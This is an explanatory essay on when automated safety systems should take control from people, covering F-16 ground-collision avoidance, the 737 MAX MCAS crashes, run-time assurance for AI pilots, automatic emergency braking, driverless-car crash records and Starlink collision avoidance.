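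This order is easier to understand given how rarely an aircraft is about to hit the ground. Suppose a fleet has one real emergency in every 100,000 flight hours and the system intervenes needlessly once in every 1,000. Pilots would experience 100 needless recoveries for each rescue. As the FAA VAIL Project's *gcas introduction* explains, constant nuisance recoveries can distract or disorient pilots, and the system can't protect them if they switch it off. LeClair and colleagues say private pilots often ignore or disable existing ground-warning systems for this reason.

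The ranking also means that the system does nothing unless it can establish both that there is real danger and that acting would make the flight safer. This default is reasonable because the pilot is usually awake and flying competently. But an unconscious pilot whose aircraft has a faulty navigation sensor may get no help. The designers accepted in advance, when they had time to think about it, that some people will die in such cases.

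### The record

By autumn 2010, AFRL's testing had covered 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure, according to Shapiro. But pilots resisted the system at first because they feared nuisance alerts and didn't want to give up control. Service to America Medals, an awards programme for US government employees, reports that a rescue weeks after installation changed many minds.

AFRL's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives an official count of 12 pilots and 11 aircraft saved since September 2014. The newest dated figure is from 2 December 2026, when NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* quoted Tal Galaor, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division, as saying that the system had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s.

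The count rose faster in the early years. An earlier AFRL article already listed 11 pilots and 10 aircraft saved, with the latest confirmed save in July 2020. The slowdown could reflect fewer emergencies, less flying or slower reporting. In about 2016, the Air Force forecast that the system would save ten lives and more than 14 aircraft over the F-16's remaining service. The system has passed the forecast for lives but has not yet reached the one for aircraft.

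The system reached the F-35 in 2019, Israel is about to fit it to its F-16s, and Aviation Week, a trade magazine, reports that the US Navy will add it to two types of carrier aircraft.

AFRL also says Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of controlled flights into terrain in the F-16. That percentage can't be confirmed from the number of saves alone, because it doesn't include the crashes the system failed to prevent. Checking it would require counting every such crash and near-crash in aircraft with the system working.

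Calling an incident a save means judging what would have happened without the system. Shapiro describes a case in which a student lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8g. The instructor, Luke O'Sullivan, called "Two recover" over the radio as the jet dived. The aircraft was less than four seconds from the ground when it rolled upright and climbed. O'Sullivan didn't know at first whether the student had woken up or Auto GCAS had acted. They worked it out after the flight from a recording of the student's head-up display, which projects flight data in front of the pilot.

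That case is convincing because the student was unconscious and had almost no time left. Saves are harder to judge when the pilot is awake. One pilot told Service to America Medals that an unexpected automatic recovery "prompted me to aggressively recover my aircraft". The system may have saved that pilot by acting as an alarm, but the pilot might have noticed the danger a moment later anyway. Because Auto GCAS acts so late, though, the pilot would have had very little time to notice.

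### Measuring the harm as well as the saves

A count of saves also leaves out any crashes that a safety system causes. LeClair and colleagues include them by using the risk ratio, a measure that specialists already apply to TCAS:

risk ratio = collision risk with the system / collision risk without it

A ratio below 1 means that the system makes flying safer, and a ratio above 1 means that it makes flying more dangerous. The risk with the system has three parts:

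risk ratio = (unpreventable + unresolved + induced) / collision risk without the system

Unpreventable risk comes from situations that the design doesn't cover. For example, the system may switch off when the landing gear is down so that it doesn't interrupt landings. Unresolved risk comes from failed attempts to avoid the ground. Induced risk is danger that the system creates where there was none.

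Suppose a fleet without the system would have 20 collisions with the ground in a million flight hours. With the system, the fleet has four unpreventable collisions, one unresolved and one induced, so the risk ratio is 6/20, or 0.3. If a software error raised the number of induced collisions to 16, the ratio would be 21/20, or 1.05, and the fleet would be slightly worse off than without the system. The system's makers could still truthfully report 15 saves, because it would still prevent 15 of the original 20 collisions.

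LeClair and colleagues propose these limits for light aircraft, most of them adapted from the rules for TCAS:

| Event | Proposed limit |
|---|---|
| Nuisance activation when cruising at least 1,000 ft above mountainous ground | 1 in 1,000 flight hours |
| Nuisance activation when flying continuously at the minimum clearance over mountains | 1 in 10 flight hours |
| Failure of the system to do its job | 1 in 1,000 flight hours |
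| False activation that creates a collision risk, near an airport | 1 in 10,000 flight hours |
| False activation that creates a collision risk, en route | 1 in 100,000 flight hours |

The limit of one failure in 1,000 hours makes sense only as a cap on how often the equipment is out of order. Aircraft probably come close to hitting the ground far less often than that, so even a system that never worked would meet the limit if it counted failed rescues. A separate requirement is that, when the system acts, it must be more likely to avoid the ground than an average pilot would be with the same time left.

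The limits on induced risk are looser than they look. In 2019, US private and other non-airline flying had 0.98 fatal accidents per 100,000 flight hours from all causes. A dangerous false activation once every 100,000 hours would roughly double that rate if it always ended in a fatal crash. LeClair and colleagues expect pilots to disconnect the system before that happens. They think pilots are likely to do so correctly in clear daylight, but in cloud a pilot must first check other instruments to tell whether the activation is false. The case for the system therefore depends partly on pilots responding quickly and correctly, which the system is supposed to make unnecessary.

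The design also limits the harm a false activation can do. Auto GCAS sends its commands through a separate autopilot, which moves the controls only at normal rates, whatever the command. A faulty command could still steer the aircraft the wrong way, but it couldn't slam the controls to their limits. If the position, altitude or airspeed data become too inaccurate, the system should go into standby.

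LeClair and colleagues based their recommendations on 53 test flights, totalling 61.3 hours, of a research aircraft with a commercially available autopilot. The system avoided the ground when the crew recreated real accidents, and it had few nuisance activations. The flights also revealed critical software deficiencies.

Such a short test can't establish the proposed failure rates. A fault that never appeared in 61.3 hours of testing could still occur as often as about once every 20 hours, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing by flight alone that a fault occurs less than once in 100,000 hours would take about 300,000 hours without one. LeClair and colleagues therefore recommend large numbers of simulated flights with randomly varied conditions, although these can reveal only the faults that the simulation can reproduce.

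### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) is the best-known example of induced risk. The 737 MAX's engines were larger and mounted further forward than those on earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. MCAS compensated by adjusting the tail to push the nose down. It followed a fixed rule and relied on only one of the aircraft's two sensors that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

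On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, a false sensor reading made MCAS repeatedly push the nose down, although the aircraft was in no danger of stalling. The crew countered it more than 20 times before losing control. A false reading triggered MCAS again on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

Each MCAS command lasted less than ten seconds, but the system could act again five seconds after the pilots had corrected it. Boeing had limited each command without adequately limiting repeated commands, much like the purchasing agent with a cap on each order but not on the number of orders. Boeing also assumed in its safety analysis that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within a few seconds. But the crews faced several misleading warnings at once, and Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manuals before the first crash.

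An override is useful only if people can still fly the aircraft after using it. Pilots could stop MCAS by switching off the electric motor that adjusted the tail. The Ethiopian crew did this, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they couldn't turn the manual wheel to correct the tail's position. They switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

The redesigned MCAS compares both sensors and does not act if they disagree. It acts only once each time the nose rises too high, and pilots can always overpower it by pulling back on the control column. LeClair and colleagues cite the FAA's 2020 report on the aircraft's return to service when they argue that designers must prove that a system prevents collisions and also look for collisions it could cause in otherwise safe flight.

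### Run-time assurance

The software in the 53-flight test used run-time assurance. A simple, well-tested monitor does not intervene in a complex controller's actions until the aircraft is about to cross a limit, then replaces the controller's command with a safe one. Auto GCAS works in much the same way, but it overrides a human pilot instead of a complex controller.

The advantage is that engineers have to prove only that the monitor and the safe action work. They don't have to prove that the complex controller always behaves well, which may be impossible if it learned its behaviour from data. NASA built the software for the light-aircraft tests from the military system's technology, with future autonomous aircraft also in mind.

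Altunkaya and Özkol base their monitor on a control barrier function, a formula that is positive while the aircraft is safe and reaches zero at the limit. In a simple version, b is the aircraft's height above the buffer and the monitor enforces

rate of change of b ≥ −k × b

With k set at 0.5 per second, an aircraft 1,000 feet above the buffer may descend at up to 500 feet per second, and one 100 feet above it at up to 50. The permitted rate shrinks towards zero as the aircraft approaches the buffer, so an aircraft that can obey the rule never goes through it. Calculating the limit doesn't require predicting the whole path.

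This simple rule would often intervene too early for a fighter pilot. Altunkaya and Özkol therefore vary its strictness with the aircraft's speed, pitch and bank, and use a second monitor to stop the recovery from stalling or overstressing the aircraft. Their design avoided the ground in 849 of 850 simulated dives, but they have not shown that it works in flight.

Engineers have tested run-time assurance on the X-62A, an F-16 that the US Air Force modified for experiments. According to Aerospace America, a system called Guardrails enforced limits on location, altitude and g-force, and human pilots tried to break them but failed. In July 2025, 3Laws Robotics, which developed Guardrails, and the Air Force Test Pilot School began extending the system to AI pilots. In the first, simulated phase, it kept the aircraft safe even when an AI pilot attempted unsafe manoeuvres.

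A monitor can enforce only limits that its designers can define and its sensors can measure. Altitude is easy to measure, but a limit against bad tactics would be much harder to write. Even a simple rule can be unsafe if its input is wrong, as happened with MCAS.

### Learned missile evasion

In autumn 2025, AI agents flew the X-62A through missile-evasion manoeuvres with people on board. Lockheed Martin and students at the Air Force Test Pilot School collaborated on the project, called Have Remy. Defense One (2026) reported that Lockheed Martin disclosed it at a conference in February 2026. Auto GCAS follows rules that engineers wrote, whereas the Have Remy agents had learned in simulation how to manoeuvre.

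Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) describes training that took hours and covered billions of simulated missions. According to the fullest account of the project, in Aerospace America, the early simulations were simplified and randomised. The engineers randomised them because no simulator matches a real aircraft exactly, and an agent that trains on one version of the physics may come to depend on that version's errors. If the physics keeps changing, the agent has to learn behaviour that works across a range of conditions, which the engineers hope will include those of the real aircraft.

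Lockheed Martin trained dozens of agents. The best agents moved on to more realistic simulators, where the students sat in a cockpit and watched the manoeuvres they would later experience in the air. At least five agents then flew on the real aircraft, over about six flights and more than 100 test points.

On each flight, a crew of two took off manually, chose an agent and a scenario on a tablet, and pressed a button to hand over control. The agent then tried to dodge a simulated missile. The crew took back control once the missile had hit or missed, or if the aircraft exceeded its safety limits. They could then try another agent or scenario.

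The agents mostly flew as the crews expected, for example by rolling upside down and pulling, or by weaving. But sometimes they made moves that Young Wu, a fighter pilot on the project, did not recognise as traditional ways to evade a missile. James Wang, a flight test engineer, recalled one agent's left turn. A pilot would normally bank left and pull, but the agent banked right and pushed, so the aircraft turned left with its belly towards the inside of the curve and the crew floated up against their straps.

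This is negative g, which people tolerate far less well than the positive g of an ordinary tight turn. The manoeuvre ended in a dive, and Wang described one of the flights as "extremely nauseating".

An unfamiliar manoeuvre could be a mistake, or it could be a good tactic that pilots avoid because it is unpleasant. A crew member has only seconds to tell which, so watching the agent is a weak safeguard unless fixed limits also apply. Whether the aircraft avoids the missile is also an incomplete measure of success, because the manoeuvre could injure the pilot. Auto GCAS's first rule covers the pilot's physical limits, and a learned agent needs an equivalent limit in its training or in a separate monitor.

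Have Remy tested whether behaviour learned in simulation would carry over to a real aircraft, and the participants agreed that it did. It did not test whether agents evade missiles better than pilots, and in some scenarios evasion was impossible. Lockheed Martin's OJ Sanchez told reporters that the aircraft had responded "in a tactically appropriate way to keep the pilot alive", but he was describing the response to one simulated threat, not a success rate.

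The tests also didn't cover when to take over, the decision that causes the most trouble for Auto GCAS. The crew started each run themselves, so the flights don't show how often an agent would maneuver the aircraft sharply in response to a false missile warning. They also don't show that the agents could adapt to lasting changes during a flight, because Lockheed Martin's engineers debugged and updated the agents between flights.

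Later work on the X-62A has used more realistic inputs. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts over eight flights, in which an agent used an operational sensor to find and approach a real aircraft.

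## Cars: emergency braking and driverless evasion

A car's stopping distance is the distance it covers before the brakes come on plus the distance it covers while braking:

stopping distance = v × t + v² / 2a

Here v is the speed, t is the delay before braking and a is the deceleration. Suppose a driver at 80 km/h, or 22 metres per second, comes round a bend and finds a stationary car 40 metres ahead. The road is dry, so the brakes can slow the car by 8 metres per second every second. If the driver needs 1.5 seconds to react, the car covers 33 metres before the brakes come on and needs another 31 metres to stop, so it hits the stationary car at 71 km/h.

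Braking one second earlier reduces the impact speed to 20 km/h. The energy of a crash is proportional to the square of the speed, so the crash has about a twelfth of the energy it would have had with later braking.

### How automatic emergency braking chooses its moment

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) is designed to gain that second. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, describes the usual sequence in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*. Radar, cameras or both detect an object ahead, and the system warns the driver. It adds force if the driver brakes too gently, and brakes by itself if the driver does nothing.

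The basic measure of danger is the time to collision, which is the distance to the object divided by the closing speed. In the example it is 40 / 22, or 1.8 seconds. The simplest systems brake when the object comes closer than a preset distance. *Credibility Assessment for Digital Twins in Vehicle-in-the-Loop Test Based on Information Entropy* describes a test in which a car moving at 5 metres per second brakes 8.5 metres from an obstacle, 1.7 seconds before it would hit. A fixed distance suits only one speed, because braking distance grows with the square of speed.

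To stop just short of a stationary object, a car has to start braking when the time to collision is v / 2a, where v is its speed and a is its deceleration. This time rises in proportion to speed. But a car that can accelerate sideways at 5 metres per second squared needs about 0.9 seconds to swerve 2 metres, however fast it is going.

| Speed | Last moment to brake and stop | Last moment to swerve | Impact speed if the brakes wait until 0.9 s |
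|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 0.9 s | 0.9 s | None |
| 80 km/h | 1.4 s | 0.9 s | 47 km/h |
| 100 km/h | 1.7 s | 0.9 s | 69 km/h |

At 50 km/h, the system can wait until the driver can no longer avoid a crash and still stop the car in time. At 100 km/h, it has to brake while an alert driver could still be about to change lanes. Suppose that at 100 km/h, 1,000 situations look like collisions 1.7 seconds before impact, but only 20 really are. By 0.9 seconds, the drivers in 900 of the harmless cases have steered or braked. A system that brakes at 1.7 seconds prevents all 20 crashes but brakes needlessly 980 times. Waiting until 0.9 seconds reduces the needless braking to 80 times, but all 20 crashes still happen, at 69 km/h.

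The designers of the F-16's ground-avoidance system faced the same choice, and they could let the system wait before acting because the aircraft can pull up so hard. A car's braking is limited by its tires' grip on the road. Better sensing is the main way to reduce both kinds of error, because it shows sooner which of the 1,000 situations are real.

AEB is automation rather than an AI agent. Its software may have learned to recognise pedestrians from examples, but the decision to brake generally follows rules that engineers set. Drivers can usually override the braking by steering or pressing the accelerator.

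### How many crashes it prevents

The largest field study, *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025), covers 98 million vehicles and police reports from 16 states. It comes from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers and the US government pool data. The researchers did not know how far each car had driven, so they compared how often a car ran into the one in front, which automatic emergency braking (AEB) should reduce, with how often it was hit from behind, which AEB should affect little.

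Cars with automatic emergency braking (AEB) were the striking car in 115,248 crashes and the struck car in 364,432, a ratio of 0.32. For cars without it, the ratio was 0.76. On those raw figures, AEB cuts front-to-rear crashes by 58%. Adjusting for the driver, the road, the weather and the age of the car lowers the estimate to 49%. The adjusted estimate was 46% for the oldest models and 52% for the newest.

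If false braking causes other drivers to hit cars with AEB from behind, the crash-based method adds those crashes to the comparison group, which makes AEB look better than it is. The distortion is probably small, because a later analysis using the mileage of individual vehicles found a similar reduction, 50% compared with 48% by the crash-based method, according to NHTSA's *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety*.

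A follow-up, PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), found a 55% reduction in front-to-rear crashes with moderate or worse injuries. Neither study's data showed whether AEB was switched on at the time of a crash. Both results reflect any tendency of drivers to watch the road less because they rely on the brake. Dekker and Woods worried that comparing people and machines separately would miss this effect.

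The benefit is much smaller for pedestrians and cyclists. PARTS estimated a 9% reduction in crashes that injured them, with a 95% confidence interval of 3% to 14%. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, had earlier estimated 25% to 27% for pedestrians. The evidence is therefore weakest for emergencies such as a child stepping into the road, which make the most intuitive case for automatic braking. The system has less time to react to the child than to a queue of traffic, and 77% of US pedestrian deaths happen in the dark.

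### Counting the false alarms

Drivers often call needless automatic braking "phantom braking". Claims Journal (2019) reported an investigation of phantom braking in the Nissan Rogue after more than 840 complaints, with reports of 14 crashes and five injuries. CBT News' *NHTSA investigates over 3 million Honda vehicles after 47 crashes reported* lists 2,876 complaints, 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents in a 2024 investigation of about 3 million Hondas.

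The United States had about 2.2 million rear-end crashes involving light vehicles in 2019, among some 275 million registered vehicles. At that rate, the 3 million Hondas would have had roughly 24,000 such crashes a year, and AEB would have prevented 12,000 of them if it halved the number. Even if drivers reported only one in 100 of the crashes caused by false braking, the total over several years would be 4,700. AEB therefore seems to prevent far more crashes than it causes, although the people in the crashes it causes might not otherwise have crashed.

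The Tesla case ended with less harm. NHTSA examined nearly 695,000 cars for unexpected braking linked to Tesla's Autopilot and related systems, and closed the case with no reported crashes or injuries, according to OECD's *US Regulators Close Tesla Phantom Braking Investigation After AI Software Updates* (2026). Drivers typically pressed the accelerator to override the braking. After Tesla changed its software in 2022, NHTSA (2026) counted 45 incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in early 2026.

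NHTSA also found that complaints rose when a recall or the investigation was in the news, so complaint counts are a poor measure of how often false braking happens. Carmakers and drivers may not agree on what counts as false. During a separate investigation of two other Honda models, Honda said some customers had an "inadequate understanding of the AEB system and its limitations", Carscoops reported. Police reports provide a fairly clear metric for the crashes AEB fails to prevent, but needless braking usually leaves no public record unless somebody complains or crashes.

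### The US rule

Nearly all new US cars already have automatic emergency braking (AEB), because 20 carmakers promised in 2016 to fit it. According to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), a system could qualify by slowing the car by only 10 mph in one of two tests, run at 12 and 25 mph.

Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, which NHTSA issued in 2024, requires much more. In tests, a car must avoid hitting the vehicle ahead at up to 50 mph if the driver does nothing, and at up to 62 mph if the driver brakes too weakly. It must also avoid hitting a pedestrian dummy, in daylight and in darkness. NHTSA expected the rule to save at least 362 lives a year. Carmakers may not fit a switch whose only purpose is to turn off automatic emergency braking, except in police vehicles.

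Carmakers objected that avoiding all contact at high speed would require the brakes to act earlier, and Honda and Nissan warned that this would ignore the possibility that the driver might still steer away. NHTSA replied that a swerve works only if the next lane is free and the driver can control the car, and that better sensors would prevent false alarms. The table shows that braking and steering do conflict at high speed, but a driver who has not reacted with 1.7 seconds left may not be planning to steer.

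The rule includes only two tests for false braking. In one, the car drives over a steel plate like those at roadworks, and in the other, it passes between two parked cars. The car must not brake by more than 0.25g in either test. NHTSA acknowledged that the tests are "by no means comprehensive". NHTSA had considered requiring cars to record each significant automatic braking event, which would have supplied the missing metric, but decided against it.

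On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for major carmakers from September 2029 to September 2031. Its *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* explains that 2025 models still struggle to avoid contact at high speed and in low light. The change is not yet final, and the agency is also asking for data on false braking. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety condemns the extension in its *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026), and Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, quotes the group calling it "an unnecessary delay".

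### Giving control back to the driver

AEB takes over for a second or two from someone who is already driving. Other systems steer, accelerate and brake for long stretches, and the driver has to take over when they fail. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies of such takeovers, most of them in simulators. Drivers took 2.7 seconds on average, but the averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Drivers took longer if they were holding a phone or tablet, and were quicker if the situation was urgent or they had already practised a takeover. Takeover times also varied more in conditions where the average was longer.

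At 80 km/h, a car covers 60 metres in the 2.7 seconds before the driver starts to act. In a 2014 simulator study, Natasha Merat and colleagues found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily after taking back control. In a 2013 experiment by Christian Gold and colleagues, drivers given five seconds' warning reacted faster than those given seven, but generally made worse decisions.

Drivers can fail to intervene even when they are watching the road. Trent Victor and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, had 76 people supervise a highly reliable car on a test track for about half an hour. The car then failed to respond to a stationary car or a bag of rubbish in its lane. Twenty-one drivers hit the object while looking straight at it, although the researchers had told them about the system's limits. Some had expected the car to deal with it. In principle, these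 drivers had enough time to react, but they waited for the car to act.

UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, separates planned handovers from emergencies. When the system prompts the driver to take over, it normally keeps driving for at least 10 seconds before it starts to bring the car to a stop. If a collision is imminent, the system has to brake or swerve. Some drivers in the experiments needed more than 10 seconds to take over, so the car must be able to stop without them.

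### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system, and an employee sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in 2019.

The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at about 44 mph. The car could have stopped in less than a third of the remaining distance. But the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it did not detect that she was walking into the car's path. Uber's engineers had also not designed it to handle pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

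The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but did not respond for one second. Uber had built in this delay, called action suppression, for fear that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. During the delay, the software was supposed to check the hazard while the human operator had a chance to take over. If hard braking could no longer prevent the collision when the delay ended, the system was designed only to give a warning and slow the car gently. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Full braking at the start of that second, at Uber's limit of 7 metres per second squared, would have cut the impact speed to about 17 mph.

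The operator had been streaming a television programme on a phone and had looked away from the road for about a third of the trip. She looked up roughly a second before the impact and began braking after it. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor safety procedures and weak supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. Some months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew in each car from two people to one.

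Uber had also disabled the Volvo's built-in emergency brake while Uber's system was driving, to keep the two from interfering. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with that brake working. The brake avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. A simple fixed rule would probably have saved Herzberg when the more sophisticated system failed, which is the argument for run-time assurance.

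Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was culpable, since an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. But Uber chose the delay and left supervision to one person doing a monotonous task. Under the standard Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues propose, much more of the responsibility belongs to the company.

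### How Waymo measures its responses

Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. Its software, which learned much of its behaviour from data, predicts what other road users will do and plans the car's path, weighing progress and comfort against the risk of a collision. Miehling and colleagues credit a self-driving car with functional agency, although most lasting changes to its behaviour come from engineers' software updates. Waymo's remote staff can answer queries the software sends, but they do not drive the car, and a passenger can only ask it to pull over. Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles* reports that the US government has proposed dropping the brake-pedal requirement for highly automated vehicles.

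Waymo judges whether its cars respond well in an emergency by comparing them with a simulated driver who is sober and always looking at the danger. It is hard to decide when that driver should react. Johan Engström and colleagues at Waymo assume that drivers expect others to behave in a certain way, and respond once what they see no longer fits. Evidence against the expectation builds up in a fraction of a second when the car ahead brakes sharply, but it may take two seconds to become clear that a car creeping forward at a junction isn't going to stop. The researchers mark on video when the evidence first appears and when it becomes sufficient, and calculate the response time from the interval between them. They fitted the relationship between interval and response time to real crashes and near-crashes.

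John Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo (2022) applied the model to reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, replacing the driver who had to respond to another person's mistake with the simulated one. The simulated attentive driver avoided 62.5% of the crashes, and Waymo's software avoided 75%. The sample was small and Waymo ran the simulations itself, but it chose a demanding comparison, because no real driver is always attentive.

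On 23 January 2026, a child ran into the road from behind a parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica. A Waymo car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting the child, who had minor injuries. Waymo said that, according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough, given that children were arriving at school. Waymo's comparison starts both drivers at the same speed, so it leaves out the possibility that a person would have slowed down before the child appeared.

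### Waymo's crash record

Crash rates cover all driving, including choices made well before an emergency. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared Waymo's crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles with human drivers' police-reported crashes in the same cities. They adjusted for where in each city the cars drove and for unreported injury crashes. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82% fewer that injured cyclists and 85% fewer that caused serious injury or death. By September 2025 Waymo's cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver, and the company reported about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries.

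Most of this research comes from Waymo or has its employees as co-authors, although US rules also require the company to report crashes to NHTSA. The human average includes drunk drivers and old cars, so it is easier to beat than a sober driver in a new car. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re partly addressed this problem by comparing Waymo's insurance claims with those of drivers of recent models with modern safety systems. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury claims.

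Deaths are harder to assess. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has argued that it is too early to conclude that driverless cars kill fewer people. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was at least as safe as human drivers. Waymo had covered less than half that distance by September 2025. *Driving with Influence* (2026) points out that driverless systems have mostly operated on lower-speed roads, so the results may not carry over to faster ones.

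### Unusual scenes

Several of the best-known failures of driverless cars had little to do with reaction speed. In December 2023, a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backwards at an odd angle. Minutes later, another Waymo car hit the same pickup. The software had wrongly predicted which way the pickup would move, and every car in the fleet had the same flaw. Waymo recalled the software in 444 vehicles. Two human drivers might also have hit the pickup, but they would have been less likely to make the same mistake.

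In December 2025, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles after its cars illegally passed stopped school buses. The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted at least 19 cases, some of them after Waymo had updated the software to fix the problem. A car has plenty of time to respond to a stopped bus with flashing lights, so the software misapplied the rule rather than reacting too slowly.

In October 2023, a driverless Cruise car hit a woman in San Francisco after another vehicle had thrown her into its path. The Cruise car braked hard and stopped, but then misclassified the crash as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is a sensible default after a minor collision, but here the safe action was to stay still. The car had time to wait for someone to check before it moved again.

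Driverless cars that rely on people for help can face delays when many need it at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes requested confirmation from remote staff. The company had enough staff for ordinary days, when unusual scenes come one at a time. During the power cut, so many cars requested confirmation at once that the answers came late, and stationary cars blocked junctions.

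### Which parts of driving to hand over

The case for automating emergency braking to prevent rear-end crashes is very strong. It doesn't depend on AI agents, since a fixed rule already prevents about half of these crashes. Emergency braking for pedestrians at night is also worth automating, because a driver who hasn't reacted is unlikely to do better than the system, but the benefit so far is modest.

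Swerving is a harder case than braking, though Miehling and colleagues use evasive manoeuvres as their example. A swerving car can hit someone who was in no danger, whereas a car that brakes in its lane mainly endangers its own occupants and whoever is close behind. Waymo's results suggest that software can make such choices well on familiar city streets, but the published crash rates don't separate the effect of swerving from that of braking or more careful driving.

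The evidence is clearest against handing an emergency back to a person who has stopped driving. People are more useful in cases like the school bus, the dark traffic light and the woman under the car, where waiting a few seconds in a safe position does little harm. To get a person's help, the car has to detect that it can't interpret the scene, which the cars that hit the pickup and those that passed the school buses failed to do.

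## Satellites: thousands of avoidance decisions a week

Automatic brakes and F-16 recovery systems act when people have only seconds left. Satellite operators usually learn of a possible collision hours or days ahead, which gives a person time to decide, but some let machines decide because there are too many decisions for people to make. SpaceX's Starlink network provides internet access from more than 11,000 satellites. SpaceX (2026) told the US Federal Communications Commission that these satellites made 207,152 manoeuvres to avoid other objects from December 2025 to May 2026. That is about 1,138 a day, or one every 76 seconds.

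### From warning to thruster burn

A conjunction is a predicted close approach between two objects in orbit. According to the Hoover Institution, the US Space Force and other bodies track more than 36,000 objects larger than ten centimetres. Hejduk, Miller and colleagues explain in *Conjunction Assessment and Deconfliction Paradigm for Co-located Satellite Constellations* that a Space Force squadron checks the paths operators submit against its catalogue every eight hours. If two paths come close, the squadron sends a message with both predicted positions and the uncertainty in each.

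The uncertainty matters because radar sees most objects only a few times a day, and solar activity changes the drag of the thin upper atmosphere. Operators therefore estimate a probability of collision. In a simplified version,

P ≈ (R² / 2σ²) × e^(−d² / 2σ²)

where R is the combined radius of the two objects, d is the predicted miss distance and σ is the uncertainty in that distance. Suppose R is 10 metres and d is 500 metres. If σ is 200 metres, the probability is about 1 in 18,000. If better tracking halves σ and d stays the same, the probability falls to about 1 in 54 million. But if the new data show the objects heading straight for each other, it jumps to 1 in 200. Most alerts fade in this way as the encounter gets closer, and a few become serious.

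The European Space Agency's *Automating collision avoidance* (2019) describes how people at the agency handle collision alerts. A typical satellite in low orbit gets hundreds of alerts a week, and about two of them need hours of analysis. If the probability of a collision exceeds about 1 in 10,000, several teams prepare a manoeuvre. They check that it won't bring the satellite closer to something else, then send the commands. The agency makes slightly more than one manoeuvre per satellite per year.

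This process works for a small fleet, but Starlink would need about 1,650 analysts working 40 hours a week to handle two alerts a week for each of 11,000 satellites, assuming each alert takes three hours.

### Aeolus and Starlink 44

In late August 2019, US tracking data showed that ESA's wind-measuring satellite Aeolus might hit SpaceX's Starlink 44 at 11:02 UTC on Monday 2 September (ESA, 2019). ESA contacted SpaceX on the Wednesday before, and SpaceX replied within a day that it did not plan to move its satellite. The collision probability was then about 1 in 50,000, so neither side thought a manoeuvre necessary.

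On Thursday evening the probability of a collision passed ESA's threshold of 1 in 10,000. By Sunday it was about 1 in 1,000, and ESA decided to move Aeolus. SpaceX had not seen the later messages because of a bug in its on-call paging system, according to a company statement in SpacePolicyOnline's *ESA Urges Automated Satellite Collision Avoidance Systems After Aeolus/Starlink Maneuver*. Starlink satellites could already avoid collisions automatically, but The Space Review's *Keeping satellites from going bump in the night* reports that SpaceX had turned this function off for Starlink 44, whose orbit it was lowering in a test.

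Aeolus fired its thrusters three times on Monday morning, half an orbit before the predicted collision, to pass 350 metres higher. This timing saves fuel because a small increase in speed on one side of an orbit raises the opposite side. At that altitude, where a satellite travels at 7,700 metres per second, rising 350 metres takes only about 10 centimetres per second of extra speed.

ESA and SpaceX relied on e-mail to learn each other's intentions, and it failed over a US holiday weekend. ESA could still act safely because SpaceX had said early on that its satellite would stay on course. Slow human reactions were not the problem, since the operators had five days between the first contact and the burn.

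### What a Starlink satellite decides

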